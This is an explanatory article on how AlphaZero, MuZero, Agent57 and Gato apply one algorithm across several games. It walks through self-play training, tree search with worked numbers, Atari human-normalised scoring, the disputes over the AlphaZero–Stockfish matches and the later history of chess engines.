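# Single algorithms that master several domains: AlphaZero, MuZero, Agent57, Gato and the pace of general AI capability

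## What does it mean for one algorithm to master several domains?

In artificial intelligence, a domain is a task or family of tasks with its own rules, inputs and actions, such as chess or the video game Pong. For most of the field's history, a program that excelled in one domain was of little use in another, because its programmers had built knowledge of the first into it. The strongest chess engines combined fast search with evaluation rules that human experts had refined over decades, and adapting one to another game took a lot of human work.

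Between 2017 and 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published four systems that depart from this pattern. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone and beat a world-champion program in each. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at those three games without being given the rules, and also set a record across 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat a standard human score on all 57. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network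 that plays Atari, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm.

All four papers use the word "general", but not always in the same sense.

### The method and the player it produces

AlphaZero, MuZero and Agent57 all use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step *t* the system receives an observation (a board position, a screen image), picks an action, and gets a reward *r*. In an Atari game the reward is usually the change in the score. In chess AlphaZero gets nothing until the game ends, and then −1, 0 or +1. The aim is to choose actions that make the total reward to come as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

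*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. For board games, γ is 1, so a point is worth the same whenever it is earned.

The part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats one cycle millions of times: the system plays, compares the network's predictions with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. AlphaZero's network makes two predictions for any position, a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the eventual result (the value).

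People choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins. These include the learning rate (which controls how much the weights change at each update), the discount, and how many lines of play the system examines before it moves.

A learning method consists of an algorithm, a network design and a set of hyperparameters. Running it in a domain produces a trained system, which is a network with its final weights plus any search that goes with it. Silver and colleagues ran the AlphaZero method three times, once each for chess, shogi and Go, starting from random weights each time. The chess run generated 44 million games of self-play, in which the system plays against itself, and the Go run generated 21 million. Neither of the resulting systems contains anything the other learned, and their weights could not be swapped because the networks have different inputs and outputs.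 The chess network reads an 8×8 board as a stack of 119 layers and assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network reads a 19×19 board as 17 layers and chooses among 362 moves. "AlphaZero plays chess and Go" is therefore true of the method but not of any single trained system.

### Four levels of generality

Someone who calls an algorithm general may be claiming any of the following.

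- Per-domain tuning: the algorithm is the same everywhere, but people pick different hyperparameters for each domain. Schrittwieser and colleagues attach a footnote to the Atari score of a rival agent, UNREAL, because its designers had tuned it game by game.
- Fixed settings: the algorithm, network design and hyperparameters all stay the same, and the method trains a fresh network in each domain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives this as the goal of Atari research, a single algorithm that learns "each of the games separately" from the pixels.
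- Shared weights: one network, with one set of weights, performs all the tasks.
- Unseen tasks: the trained system does well at something that was absent from its training, either immediately or after a little extra practice.

Reed and colleagues are unusually explicit about the difference between fixed settings and shared weights. They note that some earlier agents used one network for many Atari games, but that the common practice in reinforcement learning was to keep the same design and hyperparameters across tasks and let the weights differ. They place MuZero's line of work on board games in the second group.

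| System | Domains | Level of generality | What still differed between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Fixed settings | Weights; encoding of boards and moves; amount of random exploration |
| MuZero (2019) | Chess, shogi, Go, 57 Atari games | Fixed settings within Atari and very nearly within the board games; separate settings for the two groups | Weights; between the groups, also search size, discount, batch size and error measure |
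| Agent57 (2020) | 57 Atari games | Fixed settings | Weights; the balance of exploration and the discount, which the algorithm adjusts during training |
| Gato (2022) | 604 tasks, including games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, text and images | Shared weights; some success on unseen tasks after further training | The prompt, usually a demonstration of the task |

Some of these placements are debatable. MuZero examines 800 lines of play per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it uses a discount of 1 for board games and 0.997 for Atari. Strictly, that is tuning by family of games, but it looks like a mild case because Schrittwieser and colleagues chose the smaller search mainly to speed up their experiments and found that the Atari results did not depend much on the size of the search.

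Agent57 uses one set of hyperparameters for all 57 games, but that set includes 32 combinations of discount factor and how strongly to reward novelty. A component of the algorithm learns which combinations work best in each game, much as a person tuning by hand would. This seems like real progress in generality, since the algorithm now does some of the tuning without a person.

Gato is the only one of the four that uses one set of weights for all its tasks, and the only one tested on tasks kept out of its training. For each of four such tasks, a smaller version of the network was trained further on a limited number of demonstrations. Earlier training on other tasks helped with three of them. On the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better.

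The levels are evidence about different things and do not rank systems by strength. Gato shares its weights across hundreds of tasks but is worse at Atari than the single-game agents whose recorded play it learned from. Success with fixed settings suggests that a method needs little human help to move to a new domain. Success with shared weights shows that one system can hold many skills at once. Only unseen tasks test transfer, which means doing better or learning faster on a new task because of training on others.

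### Where the aim came from

Researchers wanted general game players well before neural networks could learn from pixels. In 1993 Barney Pell argued for programs that could take an abstract description of a game and play it with no further help. His work shaped the General Game Playing competition, an annual contest that the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, has hosted since 2005. Entrants receive the rules of each game in a compact logical form, so they are general in the sense that they can play different games from their rules.

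In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues wanted to test programs without giving them the rules. They asked for domains that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems that might come up in practice, and created by an independent party. They included the last condition because researchers mostly supplied the test problems for existing contests themselves, and so tended to reproduce their own interests. Atari games met all three conditions. Commercial developers had made over 500 of them, from shooters to puzzles, for human customers.

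The environment wraps an emulator of the console in a standard interface. At each step, the program receives a screen image of 160 by 210 pixels and a reward, and sends back one of 18 joystick actions. It also receives a signal when the game is over. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of the real machine. It is a simulator, a program that reproduces the domain exactly and with little computation, so a learner can practise for far longer than any person could.

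Bellemare and colleagues also proposed a procedure to catch methods that only look general. They tuned their own agents on five games, then ran them on 50 others picked at random. One agent, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest. In 40 of the 55 games, learning beat trivial strategies such as holding down one button, but no single method did well in every game.

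The 50 test games were new to the designers, but each agent practiced for 5,000 episodes on each game before it was evaluated. The procedure therefore measures whether a learning method with fixed settings carries over to new games, not whether a trained agent does. Much of the later work on Atari has the same limitation.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, was the first method to do well on this test with a deep neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied DQN to seven games with the same network design and hyperparameters, and it beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended this to 49 games.

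DQN's network takes in the last few frames and outputs one number per action, Q(*s*, *a*). This number estimates the discounted future reward if the player takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. Once the player has acted, received reward *r* and reached situation *s*′, a slightly better-informed estimate of that action's value is *r* plus the discounted value of the best next action.

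target = *r* + γ · max over *a*′ of Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Training changes the weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(*s*, *a*) and this target. Naive training of this kind tends to be unstable, so Mnih and colleagues made two changes. They stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in sequence. They also computed the target with an older copy of the weights, refreshed only occasionally, so that the target did not move with every update.

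The 2015 network received only the pixels, the score and the number of available actions. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, but did poorly on games that require long-term planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, which used a very similar set-up, trained each network on 200 million frames of a single game, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed.

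### Scoring against people

A score of 5,000 may be superb in one Atari game and feeble in another, so averaging raw scores across games makes no sense. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the system's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a human tester's score. Random play scores 0% and the tester 100%. A result of 200% means the system beat random play by twice the tester's margin. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human-level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games.

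The 100% mark is a single point in the human range, the span from a beginner to the best human in a domain. Where it falls in that range depends on who played the games. Mnih and colleagues used a professional games tester, while the original Arcade Learning Environment paper used a beginner who had never used an Atari 2600. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that even the standard figures may understate what people can do.

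When scores are averaged across games, a few enormous ones can pull the average far above the typical result. Bellemare and colleagues saw this with a different normalisation, when one of their methods looked far better than the others on average purely because of the game *Zaxxon*. The median, the score of the middle game, is less affected by extreme scores, but it doesn't show how well an agent plays its worst games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, that researchers were evaluating their agents in quite different ways, so small differences between papers' results mean little.

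None of this applies to chess, shogi and Go, where players compete head to head and the natural measure is who wins. The surprise in these games was how soon programs surpassed the best human players. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away when AlphaGo, the DeepMind program from which AlphaZero descends, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

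Within four years of that match, variants of one approach had reached superhuman play in three board games and high scores on most of the Atari set, but each trained player could still play only its own game. The question is whether this record is evidence about how soon AI will reach general capability, meaning competence across most of the cognitive work people do. The answer depends partly on whether the generality of a method or that of a trained system is the better indicator of the pace of progress.

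## How did AlphaZero learn chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm?

AlphaZero has the simplest design of the four systems. It is a fairly clear example of one method applied across domains, because Silver and colleagues ran nearly the same program on three games and listed what they changed between them. It was developed from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go purely from self-play. To adapt it, the team mostly removed parts that only made sense for Go.

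### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position *s* and outputs a policy **p**, which is a list of move probabilities, and a value *v*, written (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The value ranges from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. A value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

On its own the network would choose moves at a glance. Monte Carlo tree search adds look-ahead. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible continuations branching off, and it grows the tree one simulation at a time:

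1. Start at the root and follow moves down the tree, at each step choosing a move that looks good or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, run the network on it once to get **p** and *v*. If the game is over at that point, use the actual result in place of *v*.
3. Carry the value back up the path and update the running average for every move along the way. The sign flips at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

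During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move and counts how many went through each possible move from the current position. It turns those counts into fractions, which form a second list of move probabilities, **π**. Because the search looks ahead, **π** is usually a better guide than **p**, the probabilities the search started from.

The program picks its move at random in proportion to **π**, the other side does the same with the same network, and the game runs to its end. The rules then supply the result *z*, on the same scale as *v*. Each position from the game becomes a training example with two targets: *v* should have been *z*, and **p** should have been **π**. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

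*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second multiplies each move's share of the search by the negative logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then adds up the results. It is smallest when **p** equals **π**. The third is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, which discourages extreme weights.

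So the network learns to guess immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and a better network then improves the next search. The loop needs outside information to start, and only the rules provide it. When the weights are still random, *v* is noise, but simulations near the end of a game reach checkmates, whose value is exact. Roughly speaking, the network first learns to evaluate positions close to the end, and the search can then use those estimates when it starts from earlier positions.

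AlphaGo Zero generated self-play games with its best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it. AlphaZero instead updates a single network continually and always generates games with the latest weights.

### One step of the search

Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, part of the documentation for an open-source chess engine built on the AlphaZero algorithm, gives the rule for choosing a move inside the tree. The search follows the move with the highest value of

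*Q* + *C* · *P* · √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average value found so far beneath the move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have gone through it. *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of simulations that have reached the position before the move. The constant *C* sets how much weight exploration gets. If a move has no visits, AlphaZero sets its *Q* to 0, as though it led to a draw.

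For example, a position might have three legal moves and 100 visits. The first visit evaluated the position itself, and each of the other 99 continued through one of the moves. The numbers are invented except for *C*, which is 1.25, AlphaZero's starting value.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 12.5 × 0.60 / 75 = 0.100 | 0.200 |
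| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.06 | 12.5 × 0.30 / 25 = 0.150 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.50 | 12.5 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.625 | 0.125 |

The next simulation goes through B. A has the better average and the higher prior probability, but it has already had three times as many visits. Suppose the simulation ends in a position worth −0.20 to the player choosing the move. B's average drops to about 0.05, its visits rise to 25, and its total falls to about 0.195, so the following simulation goes through A. Move C looked bad the one time the search tried it, but it will eventually get another visit because its exploration term keeps growing while the other moves collect visits.

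If the search stopped at the point shown in the table, **π** would be 0.75 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.01 for C, compared with the network's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The second term of the loss would be 0.70, and it could fall to 0.61 if the network learned to match **π** exactly. If the network had valued the position at 0.08 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.08)², or about 0.85. After a draw, it would be less than 0.01.

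### What the games shared and what each one needed

AlphaZero trained on all three games with the same algorithm, network architecture (apart from the size of its inputs and outputs), number of simulations per move (800), search settings and number of training steps. It reused the search settings that an automated procedure had tuned for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero also needed some information specific to each game. It was given the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game was over and to score it. The table lists the remaining differences. Its noise, game-length and learning-rate settings come from a post by Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a computer-chess forum.

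| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Encoded moves | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise (α) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Maximum game length, in moves | 512 | 512 | 722 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

An input plane is a grid the size of the board that records one kind of fact. For chess, 12 planes mark where each side's six types of piece stand, and two record repetitions. The input includes these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, which makes 112, and seven more planes hold castling rights, whose turn it is and two move counts. Shogi needs more planes because it has more types of piece and players can put captured pieces back on the board. Go needs planes only for the stones and whose turn it is.

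Anyone who knew the rules could write these encodings, and the details don't seem to matter much. When the team replaced the structured list of chess and shogi moves with a flat one, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical.

During self-play, the program adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the search, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives low probability. Silver and colleagues set the scale of the noise according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* argues that this setting can contribute significantly to AlphaZero's success, and that the best balance between exploring and exploiting probably varies from game to game. The noise was therefore tuned for each game, though by a formula rather than by trial and error.

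Games that ran past the maximum length counted as draws in chess and shogi, while in Go the program scored the board as it stood. The 2017 preprint listed exploration noise as the only setting that differed between games. The final paper added the learning-rate schedule, which starts ten times lower for Go.

AlphaZero had none of the handcrafted features or reference tables of Stockfish, the chess program it played against. In the 2016 version of Stockfish, people had written or tuned the values of the pieces, tables of good squares for each piece, terms for pawn structure and king safety, and many rules for which lines to search more deeply. Stockfish could also use a book of openings and tables of perfectly solved endgames.

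### Was it a blank slate?

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this is wrong. He treats what a mind can do as the product of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three, but DeepMind's programmers had supplied all of them. They programmed the tree search, none of which was learned, and supplied the rules and the shape of the board. They also used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every point of the board, so it can recognize a shape in one corner after learning it in another.

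Marcus's most interesting evidence is a comparison with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried DQN on Go and that it failed. If so, at least part of AlphaZero's strength comes from structure that people built in, and the result is evidence for building in "the right stuff". He makes clear that the DQN failure is a guess, but it is a plausible one.

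In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the final version of the AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues define *tabula rasa* as without domain-specific human knowledge or data. They offer the same algorithm's success in several domains as evidence that it learned this way. Its success at chess supports this claim because convolution suits chess much less than Go. In Go, the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, while in chess, pawns can move two squares only from their starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. A design that relied on built-in knowledge of Go should therefore have done badly at chess.

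AlphaZero also dropped a technique specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go board looks the same after rotation or reflection to get eight times as much training data from each game. AlphaZero ignored this symmetry and still won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps.

Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version of AlphaZero without convolution, or something that does a similar job, did as well with comparable training time. The chess engine Lc0 has since replaced its convolutional network with a transformer, which doesn't assume that nearby squares matter most. This is some evidence against his view, but not conclusive, because the switch doesn't show whether a transformer does as well with comparable training time.

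Both sides are probably right about their main point. AlphaZero started with a lot of structure, but nearly all of it carries over to other board games with little extra work. The two sides also roughly agree on how far it carries. Marcus grants that the same mechanisms may well reach superhuman play in any two-player, zero-sum game with discrete moves, no hidden information and no chance. In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) claim success for "potentially any perfect information game".

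The main question is whether success on tasks in this class is evidence about tasks outside it. Marcus expects the method to work less well the further a task is from these games. Results in chess, shogi and Go can't settle the question, because all three games have every property on his list.

### The matches and the complaints

In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played leading programs in 100 games each of chess (Stockfish 8), shogi (Elmo, the 2017 computer champion) and Go (a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days). The 2018 paper repeated the tests under different conditions.

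| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's computer | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 championship |

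The chess result caused a stir, and complaints soon followed. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from top grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of the original authors of Stockfish. Romstad called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of how DeepMind had set up his program. His main points were these:

- Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognising critical moments and spending extra time on them. With exactly one minute for each move, this was useless.
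- The hash table was far too small for the number of threads. Stockfish uses this block of memory to store positions it has already analysed, so that it doesn't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same place.
- The version was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. A critic quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) also found the time control odd, since almost all competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

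A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish, searching 70 million positions a second at about 10 bytes per position, would write 700 MB a second. It would therefore overwrite its whole hash table in little more than a second, while each search lasted a minute. Another contributor reasonably asked whether anyone had measured the benefit of a bigger table.

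Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was mostly wrong. AlphaZero used thousands of chips for training, but it played its matches on one machine with four of Google's specialised processors. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, well beyond what a laptop offers.

The 2018 matches addressed most of these objections. Stockfish managed its own time and used the set-up from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where it had become world champion. AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, a variant with a strong opening book, and Stockfish in games that started from each of the most popular human openings. According to McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018), AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a thirtieth of Stockfish's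 time.

The critics were right about the margin, though. In the second match, draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, and AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to 57%. That cut its lead on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, from about 100 points to about 50. The second match changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show which complaint mattered most.

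A few other figures changed between the papers, including AlphaZero's reported search speed in chess, which went from 80,000 positions a second in the preprint to 60,000 in the final version. Lai said on the forum that he believed the first figure came from the starting position, while the second covers all the moves of the games.

AlphaZero did slightly better at Go than the specialised program, AlphaGo Zero, when both had equal training. The result is weaker than it sounds because AlphaZero did not play a stronger version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for 40 days and 3.1 million steps.

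The complaint that the hardware was unequal had no good answer, because Stockfish can't use the specialised chips that AlphaZero needs, and AlphaZero would run very slowly on ordinary processors. DeepMind also did not release the program. When a forum member asked for the code and networks, Lai replied that releasing them would be a lot of work for little scientific value, and that the published pseudocode was enough for others to replicate the method.

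### What happened to chess engines afterwards

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source project started in January 2018, replicated AlphaZero's approach using volunteers' computers for self-play training. It lost the TCEC final of February 2019 to Stockfish by 50.5 to 49.5, then won the next one in May 2019 by 53.5 to 46.5, becoming the first neural-network engine to take the title. In 2020 it beat Stockfish again in another TCEC final, and *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports a win in a different competition. These public matches showed that AlphaZero's method could produce play at Stockfish's level without DeepMind's involvement.

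Stockfish regained the title in July 2020. A month later, its developers made the biggest change in its history by adding a small neural network to judge positions, with a design that first appeared in shogi programs. Most chess moves change only two squares, so the program updates the output of the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

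The rest of Stockfish remained a traditional engine built around alpha-beta search, which looks for each side's best move and skips any line that cannot affect the decision.

Silver and colleagues had given a reason to doubt that alpha-beta search would work well with a neural network. Alpha-beta carries a single extreme evaluation up to the root, so one large mistake by the network can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages over many evaluations, so the mistakes tend to cancel out. They also noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had so far been weaker than programs with faster, handwritten evaluations. Once the network needed little enough computation, the combination worked very well. Stockfish later dropped its handwritten evaluation, and its developers now train its networks on data from the Leela project.

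Stockfish has won every TCEC season since. It beat Leela in the September 2025 final with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In 2026 the engine Reckless took Leela's usual place in the final and lost 59 to 41. That was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

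Leela is still close to Stockfish. The forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reports that Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in the six previous finals, and 50% in its few games against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying division.

Leela has also moved away from the general recipe, through small changes by developers who have worked on one game for years. Its network predicts separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, as well as the number of moves left in the game. The developers have also changed how the search treats untried moves.

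The evidence from chess on general versus specialised designs is therefore mixed. The same general program caught up with decades of specialised work in both chess and shogi, using little more than the rules. It did not keep its lead in chess, where the best engine now combines a learned evaluation with a search that people have refined specifically for chess. Learning evaluates positions better than the specialists' own judgement did, but their search still seems to be worth a few dozen Elo points.

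## How did MuZero learn games without being told the rules?

AlphaZero could look ahead only because people had programmed the exact rules of each game into its search. Those rules are easy to program for chess, but for most real problems nobody can write a program that simulates the problem both accurately and quickly. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model, a network that predicts what follows an action. MuZero also uses this model to rule out illegal moves deeper in the search tree and to score finished games.

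Earlier learned models mostly tried to predict the next screen image or the full state of the environment. This takes a lot of computation and uses most of the network's capacity on details that don't affect the decision. The best Atari agents were therefore model-free. Like DQN, they learned which actions earn reward without predicting what happens next in the game. But model-free agents were far behind the best programs in chess and Go, where precise look-ahead matters most.

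MuZero's model predicts only the reward, the value and the policy. In *MuZero*, a DeepMind blog post, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explain this choice with an analogy to rain, where it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model where each raindrop falls.

### Three networks

MuZero has three networks, which train together:

- The representation network *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state *s*⁰, a large block of numbers.
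- The dynamics network *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network *f* takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

*s*⁰ = *h*(observations)

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, except that each point in the tree holds a hidden state instead of a real position. Each simulation applies *g* once to add a new hidden state to the tree and *f* once to evaluate it.

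For training, MuZero picks a moment from a stored game and runs *h* on what the player saw. It then applies *g* five times in a row, feeding in the five actions that the player actually took but none of the later observations. This is unrolling the model. At the start and after each step, training compares the predictions with the record:

*l* = Σ [ *l*ʳ(*u*, *r*ᵏ) + *l*ᵛ(*z*, *v*ᵏ) + *l*ᵖ(**π**, **p**ᵏ) ] + *c*‖θ‖², summed over *k* = 0 to 5

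Here *u* is the real reward at that step, *z* is the value target, and each *l* measures the error in one prediction. **π** and the last term are the same as in AlphaZero's loss.

The aim of this loss is a value-equivalent model, in which any course of action earns the same total reward as it would in the real domain. The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing a variant of MuZero's loss also reduces a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. However, the proof covers only the policy that generated the training data, while planning is useful mainly for judging other policies.

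### One move in Go

Suppose MuZero is choosing a move in the middle of a game of Go.

1. The representation network receives the last eight board positions and produces a hidden state of 256 planes, each 19×19, or about 92,000 numbers.
2. The prediction network gives a probability for each of 362 moves and a value. MuZero asks the real game which moves are legal and rules out the others.
3. The search runs 800 simulations, which take about a tenth of a second. To try a move, it marks the chosen point with a 1 on a grid of zeros, and the dynamics network combines this grid with the current hidden state to produce the next one.
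4. MuZero picks a move at random in proportion to the simulations that went through it. The real game places the stone and returns the new board, and the process starts again.

If a move in step 3 captures stones, no code removes them, so the dynamics network has to change the hidden state so that later predictions are made as if the stones were gone. The search can also include illegal moves further down the tree, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can continue past the end of a game, so the network learns in training to keep predicting the same result from there.

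### One move in an Atari game

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the representation network receives the last 32 frames, shrunk to 96×96 pixels, and the last 32 actions. It needs the actions because a joystick movement doesn't always have a visible effect. The hidden state, 256 planes of 6×6, is much smaller than in Go, and the search runs only 50 simulations. MuZero repeats the chosen action for four frames before it searches again.

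Points arrive throughout the game, so the search adds the discounted predicted rewards along each path to the discounted value of the last hidden state. This total could be 20 in one game and 200,000 in another, which would upset the balance between the average value *Q* and the exploration term. MuZero therefore rescales *Q* to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree, so people don't have to set a scale for each game.

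The value target changes too. In Go it is the final result, but an Atari game can last half an hour, so MuZero adds the real rewards of the next ten steps to the search's estimate of what comes after them. For example, if the player scores 10 points on the third step, and the search after the tenth step estimates a value of 200, the target is 0.997² × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 200, or about 204. The network predicts a compressed version of this number. A formula similar to a square root turns 204 into about 13.5 and 10,000 into about 109, so that games with very different scores can share the same settings.

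### What people still supplied

MuZero looked ahead in its search without using the rules, but it still trained by playing the real game. An exact program ran every training game, computed the rewards and listed the legal moves at the root of each search. For each Atari game, the main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed.

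The encodings also contain a little knowledge of the rules. In chess, for example, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly. The move encoding has separate planes for promotion to each type of piece.

They also chose different settings for the two groups of games:

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
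| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Value target | Final result | Ten steps of reward, then the search's estimate |
| Reward prediction | Not trained | Trained |
| Choice of training positions | All equally likely | Positions with larger value errors more likely |
| Chips for training | 16 | 8 |
| Chips for playing training games | 1,000 | 32 |

Some of these differences follow from the games, since Go has no reward to predict in the middle of a game. So MuZero extended one algorithm to a new kind of domain with modest changes, but in practice it still needed a simulator. Without one, it would have to learn from real experience, which is usually slow and expensive.

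### How well did it play?

After a million training steps in each game, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go it used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics network adds to the computation already stored in the hidden state, which deepens the analysis of the position.

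These comparisons allowed about a tenth of a second per move. They show that the learned model was good enough to reach AlphaZero's level at that speed. They don't show how MuZero would have done in chess against Stockfish at tournament speed.

On the 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records both with almost unlimited data and with 200 million frames per game. The agents it was compared with were all model-free.

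| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 434% | 1,696% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not reported |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

These are human-normalised scores. MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 games with about half as many frames, although its median was only 6% higher. Very high scores in games such as *Time Pilot*, where it exceeded 28,000%, greatly raised its mean. It learned nothing useful in a few other games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

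MuZero Reanalyze uses less data because it searches positions from old games again with the latest network. The new search usually recommends better moves than the original did, so the network gets better training targets without playing more games.

### Why did search help less in Atari?

In Go, the fully trained MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points when its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. That is roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. The gain nearly matched AlphaZero's with the exact rules, even though MuZero's searches were far longer than any in its training.

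In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the model is probably less accurate in Atari, so a deeper search accumulates more errors. They add that the policy network had probably learned most of what the search could find by the end of training. Another likely factor is that a game of Go can depend on one exact sequence of moves, while most Atari games reward quick, roughly correct reactions.

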